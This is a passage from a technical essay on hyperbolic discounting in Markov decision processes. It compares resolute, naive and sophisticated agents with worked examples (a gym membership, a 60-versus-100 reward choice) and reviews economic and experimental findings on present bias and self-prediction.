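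Skalse and Abate call an agent resolute if it keeps to the preferences it had at the start, and they define Q-values for it that take elapsed time as an extra input. Their printed formula gives the immediate reward full weight at every step, but the weight should be d(n), as in the recursion above. With full weight, the formula leads to the wrong action in one of their examples.

### One state, two best actions

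Suppose a state offers 60 units now or 100 units two steps later, and the agent weights rewards by 1/(1 + t), with t counted from the start of the task. If it arrives at step n, taking the 60 is worth 60/(1 + n). If it waits, it earns nothing for two steps and then collects the 100 at step n + 2, so waiting is worth 100/(3 + n). The recursion gives

V(s, n) = max(60/(1 + n), 100/(3 + n)).

The two rewards have equal value at n = 2. The table also shows what an agent would do if it restarted its count of delays on arrival. The reward of 60 would then always be worth 60 and the reward of 100 always 33.3.

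| Step of arrival | Value of the 60 from the start | Value of the 100 from the start | Agent with weights fixed at the start | Agent that recounts on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | Takes the 60 | Takes the 60 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | Takes the 60 | Takes the 60 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Either | Takes the 60 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 16.7 | Waits | Takes the 60 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 7.69 | Waits | Takes the 60 |

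These are the same values as when the agent first compared the 60 and the 100 from different distances. In that comparison, the agent moved closer to one pair of rewards with fixed dates, whereas each row here is for a different arrival time with its own pair of dates.

The agent with fixed weights takes the 60 if it arrives before step 2 and waits if it arrives after. When it arrives late, both rewards fall on the flat part of the hyperbola, where two more steps of delay lower a reward's weight only slightly.

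No stationary policy can do this, and restricting the agent to one lowers the best average value it can get. Suppose the agent has an equal chance of reaching the state by a short path at step 1 or by a long path at step 4. The best plan takes the 60 at step 1, worth 30, and waits at step 4, worth 100/7 or about 14.3, for an average of 22.1. Always taking the 60 averages 21.0, and always waiting averages 19.6. A stationary policy that picks randomly between the two actions averages between 19.6 and 21.0.

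Skalse and Abate use a similar task to prove that some tasks have no stationary resolute policy. Their agent chooses between 2 units now and 3 units a step later, again with k = 1, and it starts either in the state where it makes this choice or two steps before it. If it chooses at step 0, the immediate reward is worth 2 and the later one 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it chooses at step 2, the values are 0.67 and 0.75, so it waits. If the immediate reward were not discounted at step 2, the agent would compare 2 with 0.75 and wrongly take the 2.

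Elapsed time matters only when the agent can reach the same state at different steps. In the gym example, a new member is always at step 1, so the stationary policy "if you are a member, exercise" carries out the original plan. A modeller can also remove the time-dependence by making the clock part of the state, so that "at the choice, step 1" and "at the choice, step 4" become two states. The policy is then stationary, although the agent behaves as before.

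### Why time-dependence is not reversal

In the example with two paths, the short path leads to 60 units at step 1 or 100 at step 3, and the agent takes the 60. The long path leads to 60 units at step 4 or 100 at step 6, and the agent waits for the 100. These are choices between different pairs of rewards, so they don't show that the agent has changed its mind, though an observer who sees both might conclude that it has. A reversal would require its preference to change within one of these pairs.

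The agent's preference within each pair stays the same. At step 0 it plans to wait if it takes the long path, because 100/7 is more than 60/5. When it arrives at step 4, the weights are still 1/7 and 1/5, so it waits. At step 5 it has no reason to regret waiting.

An agent that recounts delays when it arrives at the state reverses its preference. At step 0 it has the same weights as before and makes the same plan to wait on the long path. At step 4 it counts the 60 as immediate and the 100 as two steps away, so their values are 60 and 33.3, and it takes the 60. Yet it follows a simpler rule than the agent that kept its plan, because it takes the 60 no matter when it reaches the state.

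Time-dependent policies are also common among agents that do not discount hyperbolically. For example, if an agent doesn't discount but the task ends after step 10, it should wait for the 100 if it reaches the choice at step 5, but take the 60 if it reaches the choice at step 9, because the 100 would come too late. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* notes that a stationary policy may not be enough when the horizon is finite, even if the discount factor is constant. Acting differently early and late in a task is therefore weak evidence of preference reversal.

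One objection to using the fixed-weight agent as a model of a hyperbolic discounter comes from Strotz, who argued that it is not rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best, if it no longer is. Whether this applies depends on why the agent keeps to its plan. An agent that cares about dates still gives the two rewards the weights 1/5 and 1/7 at step 4, so it has no conflict and the objection does not apply. The objection does apply to an agent that prefers the immediate 60 at step 4 but keeps to its plan out of resolve, because it is acting against its present preference. Both agents make the same choices, so an observer could not distinguish them by their actions alone.

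### An unknown risk

An agent can have a good reason to behave like the fixed-weight agent, which may seem artificial because few people attach hyperbolic weights to dates counted from an arbitrary starting day. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from the idea that a future reward should count for less if something might prevent the agent from getting it. The hazard rate λ is the chance per unit of time that this happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward survives for a time t is e^(−λt), so an agent that cares only about expected reward discounts exponentially.

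Suppose instead that the hazard is constant but the agent does not know its value. Let the agent's initial belief, or prior, be an exponential distribution with mean k:

f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k).

To find the chance S(t) that the reward survives until t, the agent averages e^(−λt) over all possible hazards, weighting each by how likely it is:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ,

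with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. The last integral equals 1/(1/k + t), and so

S(t) = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, although each possible hazard alone would give an exponential one. The curve flattens because a high hazard would probably have destroyed the reward early. If the reward is still there after a long time, the hazard is probably low, so waiting slightly longer adds little risk.

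If the agent has survived to step n, it should use Bayes' rule to update its prior over the hazard rate λ. It multiplies the prior by e^(−λn), the chance of surviving that long at hazard λ, and then rescales. The result is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + n)), so the distribution is still exponential, but its mean falls from k to k/(1 + kn). With k = 1, ten steps of survival reduce the expected hazard from 1 to 1/11.

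The updated weight on a reward at date τ is the chance of surviving until τ, given survival until n:

S(τ)/S(n) = (1 + kn)/(1 + kτ).

With k = 1, the agent at the start gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to rewards that are zero, one and two steps away. After it survives two steps, its weights for the same delays are 1, 3/4 and 3/5. It then values 100 units two steps away the same as 60 units now. It also valued these same two rewards equally at the start.

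This agent discounts hyperbolically at every moment, and its policy depends on time. If it reaches the choice at step 1, the 100 is worth 50, so it takes the 60. If it reaches the choice at step 10, the 100 is worth 84.6, so it waits for the 100. It makes the same choices as the agent with fixed weights, because dividing every weight by S(n) does not change any comparison.

The agent would reverse its preference only if it returned to the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 after two steps, ignoring the evidence about the hazard that its survival provides. An unknown hazard, like the risk of a bad cheque, can therefore make choices look hyperbolic in one sitting without causing a reversal. The agent could reasonably use the original weights again for a new offer with its own unknown hazard, such as a promise from a different stranger, but that would not be a reversal because it would be choosing between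 new rewards.

### How this fits with Strotz's theorem

Strotz proved that only exponential discounting is consistent when the weights depend on delay alone. Sozou's agent discounts by 1/(1 + kt) and is still consistent, because its weights also depend on how long it has survived.

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) separates an agent's pure time preference, meaning how much less it cares about a certain but delayed reward, from the chance that the reward never comes. Halevy proves that an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is consistent exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. If ρ is the constant rate of pure time preference and r(t) is the hazard at date t, the agent's overall discount rate is ρ + r(t). A consistent agent therefore becomes more patient about distant delays if and only if the hazard falls with time.

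A falling hazard is plausible for promises, since someone who has kept one for ten years will probably keep it for an eleventh. It is less plausible for death, since the risk of dying rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people do not know how frail they are. Each year they survive is evidence that they are robust, and if they learn fast enough, the hazard they perceive can fall even while ageing raises the real one.

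Whether an agent's choices are consistent over time depends on what it is uncertain about. Halevy cites Azfar's observation that a similar model by Weitzman, in which the discount rate is unknown instead of the hazard, leads to inconsistent choices. A likely reason is that an agent who survives another year learns something about the hazard but nothing about how heavily it should discount, so it never adjusts its weights on the possible discount rates.

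### Solving for the policy

Sozou's model concerns the value of a single reward. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend it to long sequences of choices in continuous time. Their value function is the most reward an agent can expect from state x at time t, with a reward at a later time τ weighted by S(τ)/S(t).

This is the earlier recursion with one change. If W(s, n) is V(s, n) divided by d(n), so that the current reward always has a weight of 1, the recursion becomes

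W(s, n) = max over a of E[R(s, a) + (d(n + 1)/d(n)) W(s′, n + 1)].

This equation looks like the ordinary Bellman equation, except that the discount factor changes at each step. With k = 1, the factor is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4. The ordinary equation fails with these ratios, but this one works because W has a separate value for each step and the agent at step n + 1 will give the remaining rewards the same relative weights as the agent at step n.

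The continuous version is a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to how that value changes with the state and time. When the hazard is constant, the value does not depend on time, so the equation has no term for its change over time. Schultheis and colleagues use a time-dependent hazard, so their equation includes that term. They solve it approximately with a neural network that takes a state and a time as inputs. They train the network on randomly sampled states and times to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation.

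Schultheis and colleagues also allow a more general prior, a gamma distribution, which leads to the discount function 1/(1 + kt)^m. Sozou's plain hyperbola is the case m = 1. After a time t without mishap, the expected hazard is mk/(1 + kt). In a task with no end date, values stay finite if m is above 1 and rewards have an upper limit. The plain hyperbola falls just outside this condition. Their simulations use values of m above 1.

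Schultheis and colleagues present their method partly as a way to model preference reversal. They criticise an earlier method because its policy ignores time, which they say prevents it from modelling reversals. On the definition used here, however, their own agent doesn't reverse. It may prefer 60 units now to 100 units two steps later at one time and have the opposite preference at a later time, but those are different pairs of rewards. For any one pair, the ratio of the weights never changes. An agent whose policy ignores time can still reverse, as the agent that always takes the 60 on arrival does.

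### Discount functions that change with age

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, provide a general account that covers all these agents. They allow an agent to have a different set of weights at every age. Write w(n, t) for the weight that an agent of age n gives to a reward at date t. The agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, at each age n, there is a positive number c(n) such that

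w(n, t) = c(n) × w(0, t) for every remaining date t.

An agent is consistent exactly when growing older scales all the remaining weights by the same number. The proof resembles the one for Strotz's theorem. For any two dates, there are rewards between which the agent is indifferent at age 0. A consistent agent must still be indifferent between them at age n, so the ratio of the two dates' weights must be the same at both ages. This holds for every pair of dates, so all the weights must have been scaled by the same number. Conversely, scaling every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking of plans.

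Strotz's theorem covers the special case in which weights depend only on delay. Each passing period then shifts the whole discount curve by one step, and plans stay consistent only if this shift is equivalent to multiplying the curve by a constant, which is true only of exponential curves.

| Agent | Weight at age n on date t | Multiple of the weights at age 0 | Can it reverse? | Might its policy depend on time? |
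|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^(t − n) | γ^(−n) | No | Not because of discounting |
| Hyperbolic weights fixed at the start | 1/(1 + kt) | 1 | No | Yes |
| Sozou's agent, updating on survival | (1 + kn)/(1 + kt) | 1 + kn | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, recounting from the present | 1/(1 + k(t − n)) | None | Yes | No |

Weights fixed to dates need not be hyperbolic. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) discusses power discounting, in which a reward at date t has the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. An agent that discounts this way looks further ahead as it gets older, but its preferences never reverse.

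When an agent recounts delays from the present at each step, any discount curve that is not exponential makes preference reversal possible, and the shape of the curve determines the direction of the reversal. Lattimore and Hutter compare a time-consistent agent, which cares equally about all rewards before a fixed date, with an inconsistent one, which cares equally about all rewards fewer than H steps away. Suppose H is 4 and the second agent must choose between 60 units and 100 units two steps later. Three steps before the 60, the 100 is still beyond its horizon, so it prefers the 60. One step before the 60, both rewards are within the horizon, so it prefers the 100. This agent reverses towards patience, whereas a hyperbolic discounter reverses towards impatience.

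An agent that fails the test does not necessarily reverse in every task. Lamont and colleagues simulated agents that could take 4 units at any step or work through six steps for 1,000 units, and counted how often an agent's action differed from the plan it had made one step earlier. Exponential agents always followed their plans. Hyperbolic agents that recounted delays departed from theirs at only one of the eleven values of k tested, but at that value they did so at all 200 steps, each time taking the 4 units and planning to start working toward the 1,000 at the next step. There is little reason to trust the particular value of k, because the agents with larger k were the patient ones in these runs, the opposite of what the formula implies.

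An agent whose discounting is only slightly inconsistent loses little by changing its plans. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on this loss, judged by the agent's discount weights at the start. The limit depends on the total difference between the weights it uses at successive ages, so rounding errors in an exponential discount function, for example, cannot lead to a large loss.

The last row of the table also shows why the agent that reverses does not need to track elapsed time. Its weights depend only on t − n, the delay from the present, so it applies the same weights to the same delays whenever it enters a given state. It therefore makes the same new plan each time and can take the same first action. It may not carry out the rest of that plan, because one step later it will weigh the remaining rewards in different proportions.

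## What does an agent do when it plans again at every step?

An agent that replans at every step takes the first action of its latest plan and may then abandon the rest. It may start something it will not finish because it expects to follow through, or choose not to start because it foresees that it will change its mind.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

Strotz described a person who never notices that their plans keep changing. He said a person who does notice could either bind themselves in advance or look for the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Pollak (1968), in *Consistent Planning*, called the person who does not notice naive, and the person who plans around their own later choices sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, applied these labels to quasi-hyperbolic discounters and studied when each kind of person does something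 they can put off.

Skalse and Abate turn these ideas into definitions for MDPs and add the resolute agent:

- A resolute agent always acts on the discount weights it had at the start.
- A naive agent works out, in each state, the plan that is best by its present weights, and takes the first action of that plan. It ignores the possibility that it will not follow the rest.
- A sophisticated agent takes the action that is best by its present weights, given what it will really do afterwards.

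If the agent discounts exponentially, all three definitions give the ordinary optimal policies. For any other discount function, they can give different policies, as in the gym example, where the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits, and k = 1.

| Agent | At the door | Inside the gym | Value of the outcome, by the weights at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
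| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Buys, expecting to exercise | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

The resolute and naive agents both buy a membership, because at the door the plan to exercise is worth 1. Inside, exercising is worth −1, so the naive agent goes home. The sophisticated agent first works out what it would do inside. It predicts that it would go home, so a membership would cost it 1 and bring no benefit, and it doesn't buy one.

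Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, give a similar example that uses present bias instead of hyperbolic discounting. Their agent counts an immediate cost double. A yoga class brings a reward of 19. A basic membership costs 1 up front and 12 in fees and effort at the class, while a deluxe membership costs 4 up front and 10 at the class. The naive agent buys the basic membership because the doubled upfront cost plus the later cost, 2 + 12, is less than 19. It then skips the class because the cost of attending, now doubled to 24, is more than 19. The sophisticated agent foresees this, and also that it would skip the class with the deluxe membership, where the doubled cost would be 20, so it buys neither.

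Kleinberg and colleagues then add a second bias, a dislike of wasting money already spent. If quitting feels like losing half of what the agent has paid, quitting after paying 4 feels like a loss of 2, which is worse than the loss of 1 from attending. A sophisticated agent with both biases therefore buys the more expensive membership, because having paid more will make it attend the class.

Foresight changes behaviour only if the agent has an earlier choice to adjust. If the agent's only choice is between 60 units immediately and 100 units two steps later, naive and sophisticated agents both take the 60, although the naive agent had expected beforehand to take the 100.

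Foresight can also make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can collect a reward once, and the reward is 20 at step 0, 36 at step 1, 66 at step 2 and 120 at step 3. The naive agent waits at step 0, because 120/4 = 30 is more than 20, and again at step 1, because 120/3 = 40 is more than 36. At step 2 it takes the 66, which is more than 120/2 = 60. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 66 at step 2, so at step 1 it would compare 36 with 66/2 = 33 and take the 36. At step 0 it therefore compares 20 with 36/2 = 18 and takes the 20. Discounted to step 0, the naive agent's 66 is worth 66/3 = 22, so it ends up slightly better off because it falsely believed it would wait for the 120. O'Donoghue and Rabin found the same effect among quasi-hyperbolic agents when the reward is immediate.

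### How the naive agent chooses

A naive agent can use the same recursion for V(s, n) as the resolute agent, but n is now the delay from the present instead of the time since the start. The procedure has four steps:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task and calculate V(s, n) for each state s and each delay n, noting the best action each time.
2. In the current state, look up the best action at n = 0.
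3. Take that action and see which state follows.
4. Return to step 2, again with n = 0.

A resolute agent would differ only at step 4, where it would move on to n = 1, then n = 2 and so on. Here is the whole table for the gym, with the value of the best action in brackets. Blank cells are combinations the agent never needs.

| Delay | At the door | Inside the gym | After exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
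| n = 0 | Buy (1) | Go home (0) | Enjoy the benefits (30) |
| n = 1 | | Exercise (2) | Enjoy the benefits (15) |
| n = 2 | | | Enjoy the benefits (10) |

The agent's plan at the door runs diagonally through the table: buy at n = 0, exercise at n = 1 and enjoy the benefits at n = 2. Its behaviour follows the top row, because it plans again in each state and the state it is in is always at n = 0. The reversal appears in the column for the inside of the gym, where the best action is to exercise at n = 1 but to go home at n = 0.

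Skalse and Abate's naive Q-value condenses this to

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + V(s′, 1)].

At each step, the agent gives the current reward full weight and discounts later rewards as if its plan began now. Buying is then worth −1 + 2 = 1, and exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1.

Like the resolute agent's table, this one needs a row for every delay, whereas ordinary dynamic programming for an exponential discounter needs only the row n = 0. Replanning adds almost no computation. The discount function and the task stay the same at every step, so the agent can calculate the table once and look up each new plan in it. It would have to recalculate the table only if it learned something new about the task, such as a different chance of reaching some state.

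### Why a replanning agent can follow a fixed rule

The naive agent always uses the row n = 0, so its action depends only on its current state. Skalse and Abate prove that in every MDP that must end within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated agents each have a stationary policy. A resolute agent may not have one.

The sophisticated agent works out its policy backward from the end of the task, without using elapsed time. In this kind of task, the agent can never return to a state it has left, so it can sort states by the length of the longest path from each to the end. In states where every action ends the task, it picks the action with the largest immediate reward. In states one step further back, it already knows what it will do next, so it can compare its options. It repeats this step until it reaches the start.

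The agent's policy can be stationary but doesn't have to be, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions could choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday and still meet both definitions.

A fixed deadline makes the agent's policy depend on time again, as it does for an agent that doesn't discount. A naive agent with k = 1 would wait two steps for 200 units instead of taking 60 now, but it would take the 60 if the task will end before the 200 arrives. The modeller can restore a stationary policy by including the number of steps remaining in the state.

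### The present date and the date the agent is thinking about

Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, model people who plan under a deadline, as part of a study of how someone else might change the task to influence them. They write the value of an action as

Q(s, a, t, t̂),

where t is the present date and t̂ is how many steps ahead the agent is looking. It is the value that the agent perceives at date t of taking action a in state s at date t + t̂. It has two parts. The first is the reward for the action itself, weighted by d(t̂). The second is the sum of the expected rewards after that, each weighted by its delay from t, up to the deadline.

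The policy π(s, t, t̂) has the same two indices, t and t̂, and gives the action that the agent at date t thinks it would take in state s at date t + t̂. The agent takes only the actions with t̂ = 0, because each later date has become the present by the time the agent acts.

In the gym example, the agent reaches the inside of the gym at date 1. Two different entries describe exercising there:

| Entry | Calculation | Value |
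|---|---|---|
| Q(inside, exercise, 0, 1), as seen from the door | −16/2 + 30/3 | 2 |
| Q(inside, exercise, 1, 0), as seen on the day | −16 + 30/2 | −1 |

Both entries concern the same decision on the same date. At the door, the agent believes it will exercise, so π(inside, 0, 1) is "exercise". When that date arrives, it goes home, so π(inside, 1, 0) is "go home". A Q-value with a single time index could represent only one of these.

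The agent in this model is best understood as naive. It cannot be resolute, because a resolute agent would carry out at date 1 what it intended at date 0, whereas Yu and Ho's agent carries out only its newest intention. A sophisticated agent would correctly predict its later actions, so π(s, t, t̂) would always equal π(s, t + t̂, 0) and the second index on the policy would be unnecessary. Yu and Ho introduce that index because what the agent expects to do may differ from what it does. Their formula for the policy determines only the action the agent takes immediately, so a modeller has to supply a rule for the actions it imagines taking later. If the agent chooses each imagined action by working back from the deadline with today's weights, it is the naive agent defined above.

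The look-ahead t̂ corresponds to the delay n in the gym table. Because of the deadline, the agent also needs the present date t as an index, so planning takes more computation. In a task with 100 states and 50 dates, ordinary dynamic programming needs up to 5,000 values. A naive agent can look ahead to any of 50 dates at the first date, including the present, any of 49 at the second, and so on. This gives 1,275 pairs of t and t̂, and up to 127,500 values.

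### A game between successive selves

A sophisticated agent has to predict what it will do later before it decides what to do now. Economists model this as a game whose players are the same person at different times. Each player chooses only the action at its own step, but cares about all the rewards still to come, weighted by their delay from that step. Lattimore and Hutter use this approach for agents whose discount weights change with age. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy that no player would want to deviate from at its own step, whatever has happened so far, if all later players follow it.

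When the task must end, the agent can find such a policy by backward induction, solving the last step first. In the notation used for the naive agent, it chooses

π(s) = the action a that maximises E[R(s, a) + U(s′, 1)],

where U is the value of what it will really do:

U(s, n) = E[d(n)R(s, π(s)) + U(s′, n + 1)].

The naive agent finds the best action separately for each delay. The sophisticated agent finds the best action only for n = 0 and uses it at every other delay too. Inside the gym, the best action at n = 0 is to go home, so the sophisticated agent at the door also uses "go home" for n = 1, and buying is worth −1 + 0 = −1.

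There may be more than one sophisticated policy. Suppose the benefits of exercise are worth 32 instead of 30. Once inside, the agent is indifferent between exercising and going home, because −16 + 32/2 = 0. But at the door, buying is worth −1 − 16/2 + 32/3, or about 1.67, if the agent will exercise, and −1 if it will go home. "Buy and exercise" and "stay away, and go home if ever inside" are therefore both sophisticated policies. An exponential discounter never has this problem, because if it will be indifferent between two actions later, it is indifferent between them now.

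Skalse and Abate prove that ties like this can occur in MDPs with hyperbolic discounting, and that the average of two sophisticated policies may not be sophisticated. In the gym with benefits of 32, the average policy buys half the time and, once inside, exercises half the time. But if the agent will exercise half the time, buying is worth −1 + ½(2.67), or about 0.33, so it should always buy. To make the model well defined, Skalse and Abate assume that an agent chooses with equal probability among actions it is indifferent between, though sophistication doesn't require this. Under that assumption, the agent always buys and then exercises half the time.

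Tasks without an end can have several equilibria even without ties. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. The agent cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. A naive agent always prefers to wait one more step for a slightly larger reward, so it never stops and receives nothing.

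A sophisticated agent does stop, but when it stops depends on which of two equilibria it follows. In one, it would stop at every odd-numbered step. It should then stop at step 1, because waiting there would mean waiting at step 2 as well, and the next reward would be too far away to matter. In the other, it would stop at every even-numbered step, so at step 1 it should wait and get 2/3 a moment later. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 could choose between the equilibria, since it moves first, and would prefer to wait for the 2/3. They see the problem of choosing among equilibria as another reason to design agents with consistent discounting.

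A deadline determines when the agent stops, but the result is arbitrary, because adding one step to the end of the task can change what the agent does at the beginning. At the last step, the agent takes the available reward. One step earlier, it waits, because it knows it will stop at the next step. Two steps before the last, it stops, because otherwise it would wait until the last step, which is too long. Continuing backward, an agent with 11 steps stops at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, while an agent with 10 steps waits until step 2 for 2/3.

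### When small changes have large effects

Economists find the same sensitivity when they model saving. *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot* (Laibson and Maxted, 2023) studies a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic consumer with β = 0.5 who decides each period how much to spend. When each period is a year, at some levels of wealth one extra penny reduces the consumer's spending for the year by about 40%.

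The consumer knows that they will overspend next year, but less so at certain levels of wealth, so it can be worth saving much more this year to reach one of those levels. This year's spending then drops sharply at some level of wealth, which gives the consumer a reason to aim for that level the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. The gym example has a simple version of this jump. If the benefits rise from just below 32 to just above it, a sophisticated agent switches from staying away to buying and exercising, and the value of its outcome at the door jumps from 0 to about 1.67.

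Real households don't appear to behave like this, and Laibson and Maxted argue that the model predicts it mainly because its periods are too long. Income, bills and returns on savings vary unpredictably, but much of this variation cancels out over a year, so the modelled consumer can control next year's wealth quite precisely. The consumer has less control over short periods. If the period shrinks from a year to a twenty-fifth of a year, spending per period falls to about a twenty-fifth, but the typical size of the random changes falls only to a fifth, so chance overwhelms the consumer's attempts to control wealth.

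In Laibson and Maxted's simulations, models with periods of up to about two weeks gave almost the same spending patterns, without the sharp drops. The limit was shorter when the bias was stronger, at roughly a month for β = 0.5 and a week for β = 0.3. But in a version without random changes, they constructed equilibria with sudden drops however short the period was. They leave open whether the result extends to true hyperbolic discounting.

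Other researchers have avoided the problem by changing their assumptions about the agent. Laibson and colleagues wrote in 1998 that they would have preferred a β of about 0.6 but used 0.85 because strong anomalies appeared below 0.8. Others assume that people are completely naive. A naive agent believes that it will carry out its plan, so it solves an ordinary maximisation problem and has no reason to manipulate its later choices. Choukhmane (2024) notes that most applications of the quasi-hyperbolic model combine naivety with a finite horizon, which keeps the model simple and tractable.

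Convenience is a weak reason to believe that people are naive. The length of the period also matters even if they are. For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, it determines how long "now" lasts, and so which costs and rewards are not multiplied by β. Laibson and Maxted found that a model of a completely naive consumer with one-year periods was a poor approximation to the same model with short periods.

### Partial naivety

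People may know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. Economists describe this with a second parameter, β̂, the β a person expects to have in the future. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person is somewhere between. To predict a partially naive person's choices, a modeller first works out what a sophisticated agent with bias β̂ would do at every later step, which is what the person believes they will do. The modeller then finds the best current action under the person's true β, given that belief.

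In the gym example with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, exercising is worth −16 + ½(30) = −1 inside the gym, so the person goes home. At the door, buying and exercising is worth −1 + ½(−16 + 30) = 6, so the person will buy if they expect to exercise. They expect to exercise only if −16 + 30β̂ is positive, which means β̂ must be above about 0.53.

Someone with β̂ = 0.6 expects to discount the future by 40% but actually discounts it by 50%, so they foresee four fifths of their bias. They still buy the membership and waste it, exactly as a fully naive person would. To avoid the mistake in this example, a person has to foresee more than 93% of their bias. In other tasks a little awareness may be enough, depending on how close the later decision is.

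Suppose a task has an immediate cost and a later benefit, with δ = 1. The person does the task if the cost divided by the benefit is less than β, and expects to do it if that ratio is less than β̂. Their forecast is wrong only when the ratio falls between β and β̂. They correctly expect to do the task when the ratio is below that range and not to when it is above, though in the latter case they may still wish they would.

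### How well do people predict their own choices?

Researchers can measure β̂ by comparing people's predictions of their own decisions with what they later decide. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10% to 12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. Comparing predictions with actual choices, Augenblick and Rabin estimated that participants understood no more than 24% of their present bias, which corresponds to a β̂ of at least 0.96.

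Fedyk (2025) asked participants in an online experiment to predict their own and other people's choices. The estimated β was 0.82. Participants predicted their own choices as if their β were 1.03, which means no present bias, and other people's as if it were 0.87. They evidently understood present bias but did not apply it to themselves. Fedyk found that this gap was correlated with greater optimism about their own enjoyment of the task and how much time they would have.

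Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found that people were more aware of their own present bias. Over three days, participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at wages of 1 to 9 pence per task, and predicted what they would choose the following day. They chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was for the same day, and predicted a difference of 10%. About three quarters correctly predicted the direction of their bias.

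| Whose behaviour people predicted | Actual β | Believed β | Share of the bias they foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | 0.96 or more | At most 24% |
| Their own, Fedyk | 0.82 | 1.03 | None |
| Other people's, Fedyk | 0.82 | 0.87 | About 72% |
| Their own, Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | About 57% to 67% |

The last row is less certain than it looks. The estimates come from the 80 people who remained after some dropped out and others were excluded because their answers never varied or were often inconsistent. When Cerrone and colleagues estimated the biases for work and money separately, the believed β for work did not differ significantly from either the actual β or 1. The structural estimates therefore cannot rule out either full sophistication or full naivety, although a simpler regression indicated that participants foresaw some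 of the shift.

The method also affects how sophisticated participants appear. Augenblick and Rabin, and also Fedyk, paid participants after all the work was over, so they had to assume that people are equally biased, and equally aware of their bias, about work and money. Cerrone and colleagues paid on the last working day, so they could drop that assumption. When they imposed it on their own data, the believed β fell from 0.80 to 0.74 while the actual β hardly changed, which made participants look more sophisticated. If the assumption had a similar effect in the earlier studies, it can't explain why those participants seemed so naive.

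A large payment for accurate predictions would also give participants a reason to do whatever they had predicted, and a sophisticated person could use the prediction to commit themselves to a plan. Cerrone and colleagues therefore chose one prediction at random and paid only 20 pence if it was within two jobs of the actual choice. About 87% of the predictions were that close. People can thus predict almost correctly how much work they will do and still be wrong about how much present bias affects that amount.

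Under Augenblick and Rabin's estimates, a person wrongly expects to do a task when its cost is between about 83% and 96% of its later benefit. In the gym example, the cost of exercising is 53% of the benefit, so a quasi-hyperbolic person with any β in the table would exercise. The naive agent would waste the membership only if its bias were stronger than these experiments found for typing.

Naivety may also fade with experience. In *Learning about one's self*, participants predicted how much they would work on two dates. They were present-biased and at first naive, but after the first date they revised their predictions about as much as Bayes' rule implies, even when the second task was of a different kind. Someone who buys their first gym membership may therefore behave like the naive agent at first and like the sophisticated one after a few wasted months, even though the way they discount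 the future hasn't changed.

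## What do methods built from exponential discounting leave out?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount exponentially, because this lets them calculate today's value from tomorrow's. Researchers have therefore often built hyperbolic agents by averaging the values of many exponential agents. The average gives the right value for any single plan, but it doesn't determine which plan the agent expects to follow later or whether it will follow that plan. The agent could therefore be resolute, naive or sophisticated.

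### Averaging exponential weights

Take k = 1 and average γ^t over all discount factors γ from 0 to 1, counting each factor equally. The result is the hyperbolic weight:

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For other values of k, the factors need unequal weights w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). These are Sozou's prior over hazard rates, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ), so averaging with them gives 1/(1 + kt), as before. If k is 0.05, half of the total weight falls on factors above 0.966, so the agent is patient. If k is 4, half falls on factors below 0.063.

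The average of the exponential components reverses its preference even though no single component does. In the earlier choice between 60 units and 100 units two steps later, the impatient components, those with γ below about 0.775, always prefer the 60, and the others always prefer the 100. With k = 1, the impatient components supply 77% of the weight on an immediate reward but only 6% of the weight on a reward ten steps away, because their weights shrink faster with delay. The average therefore favours the 100 when both rewards are distant, because the patient components dominate, and switches to the 60 when it is available immediately.

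The same averaging works for Q-values. Fix a policy, and let r_t be the reward it earns after t steps. Then

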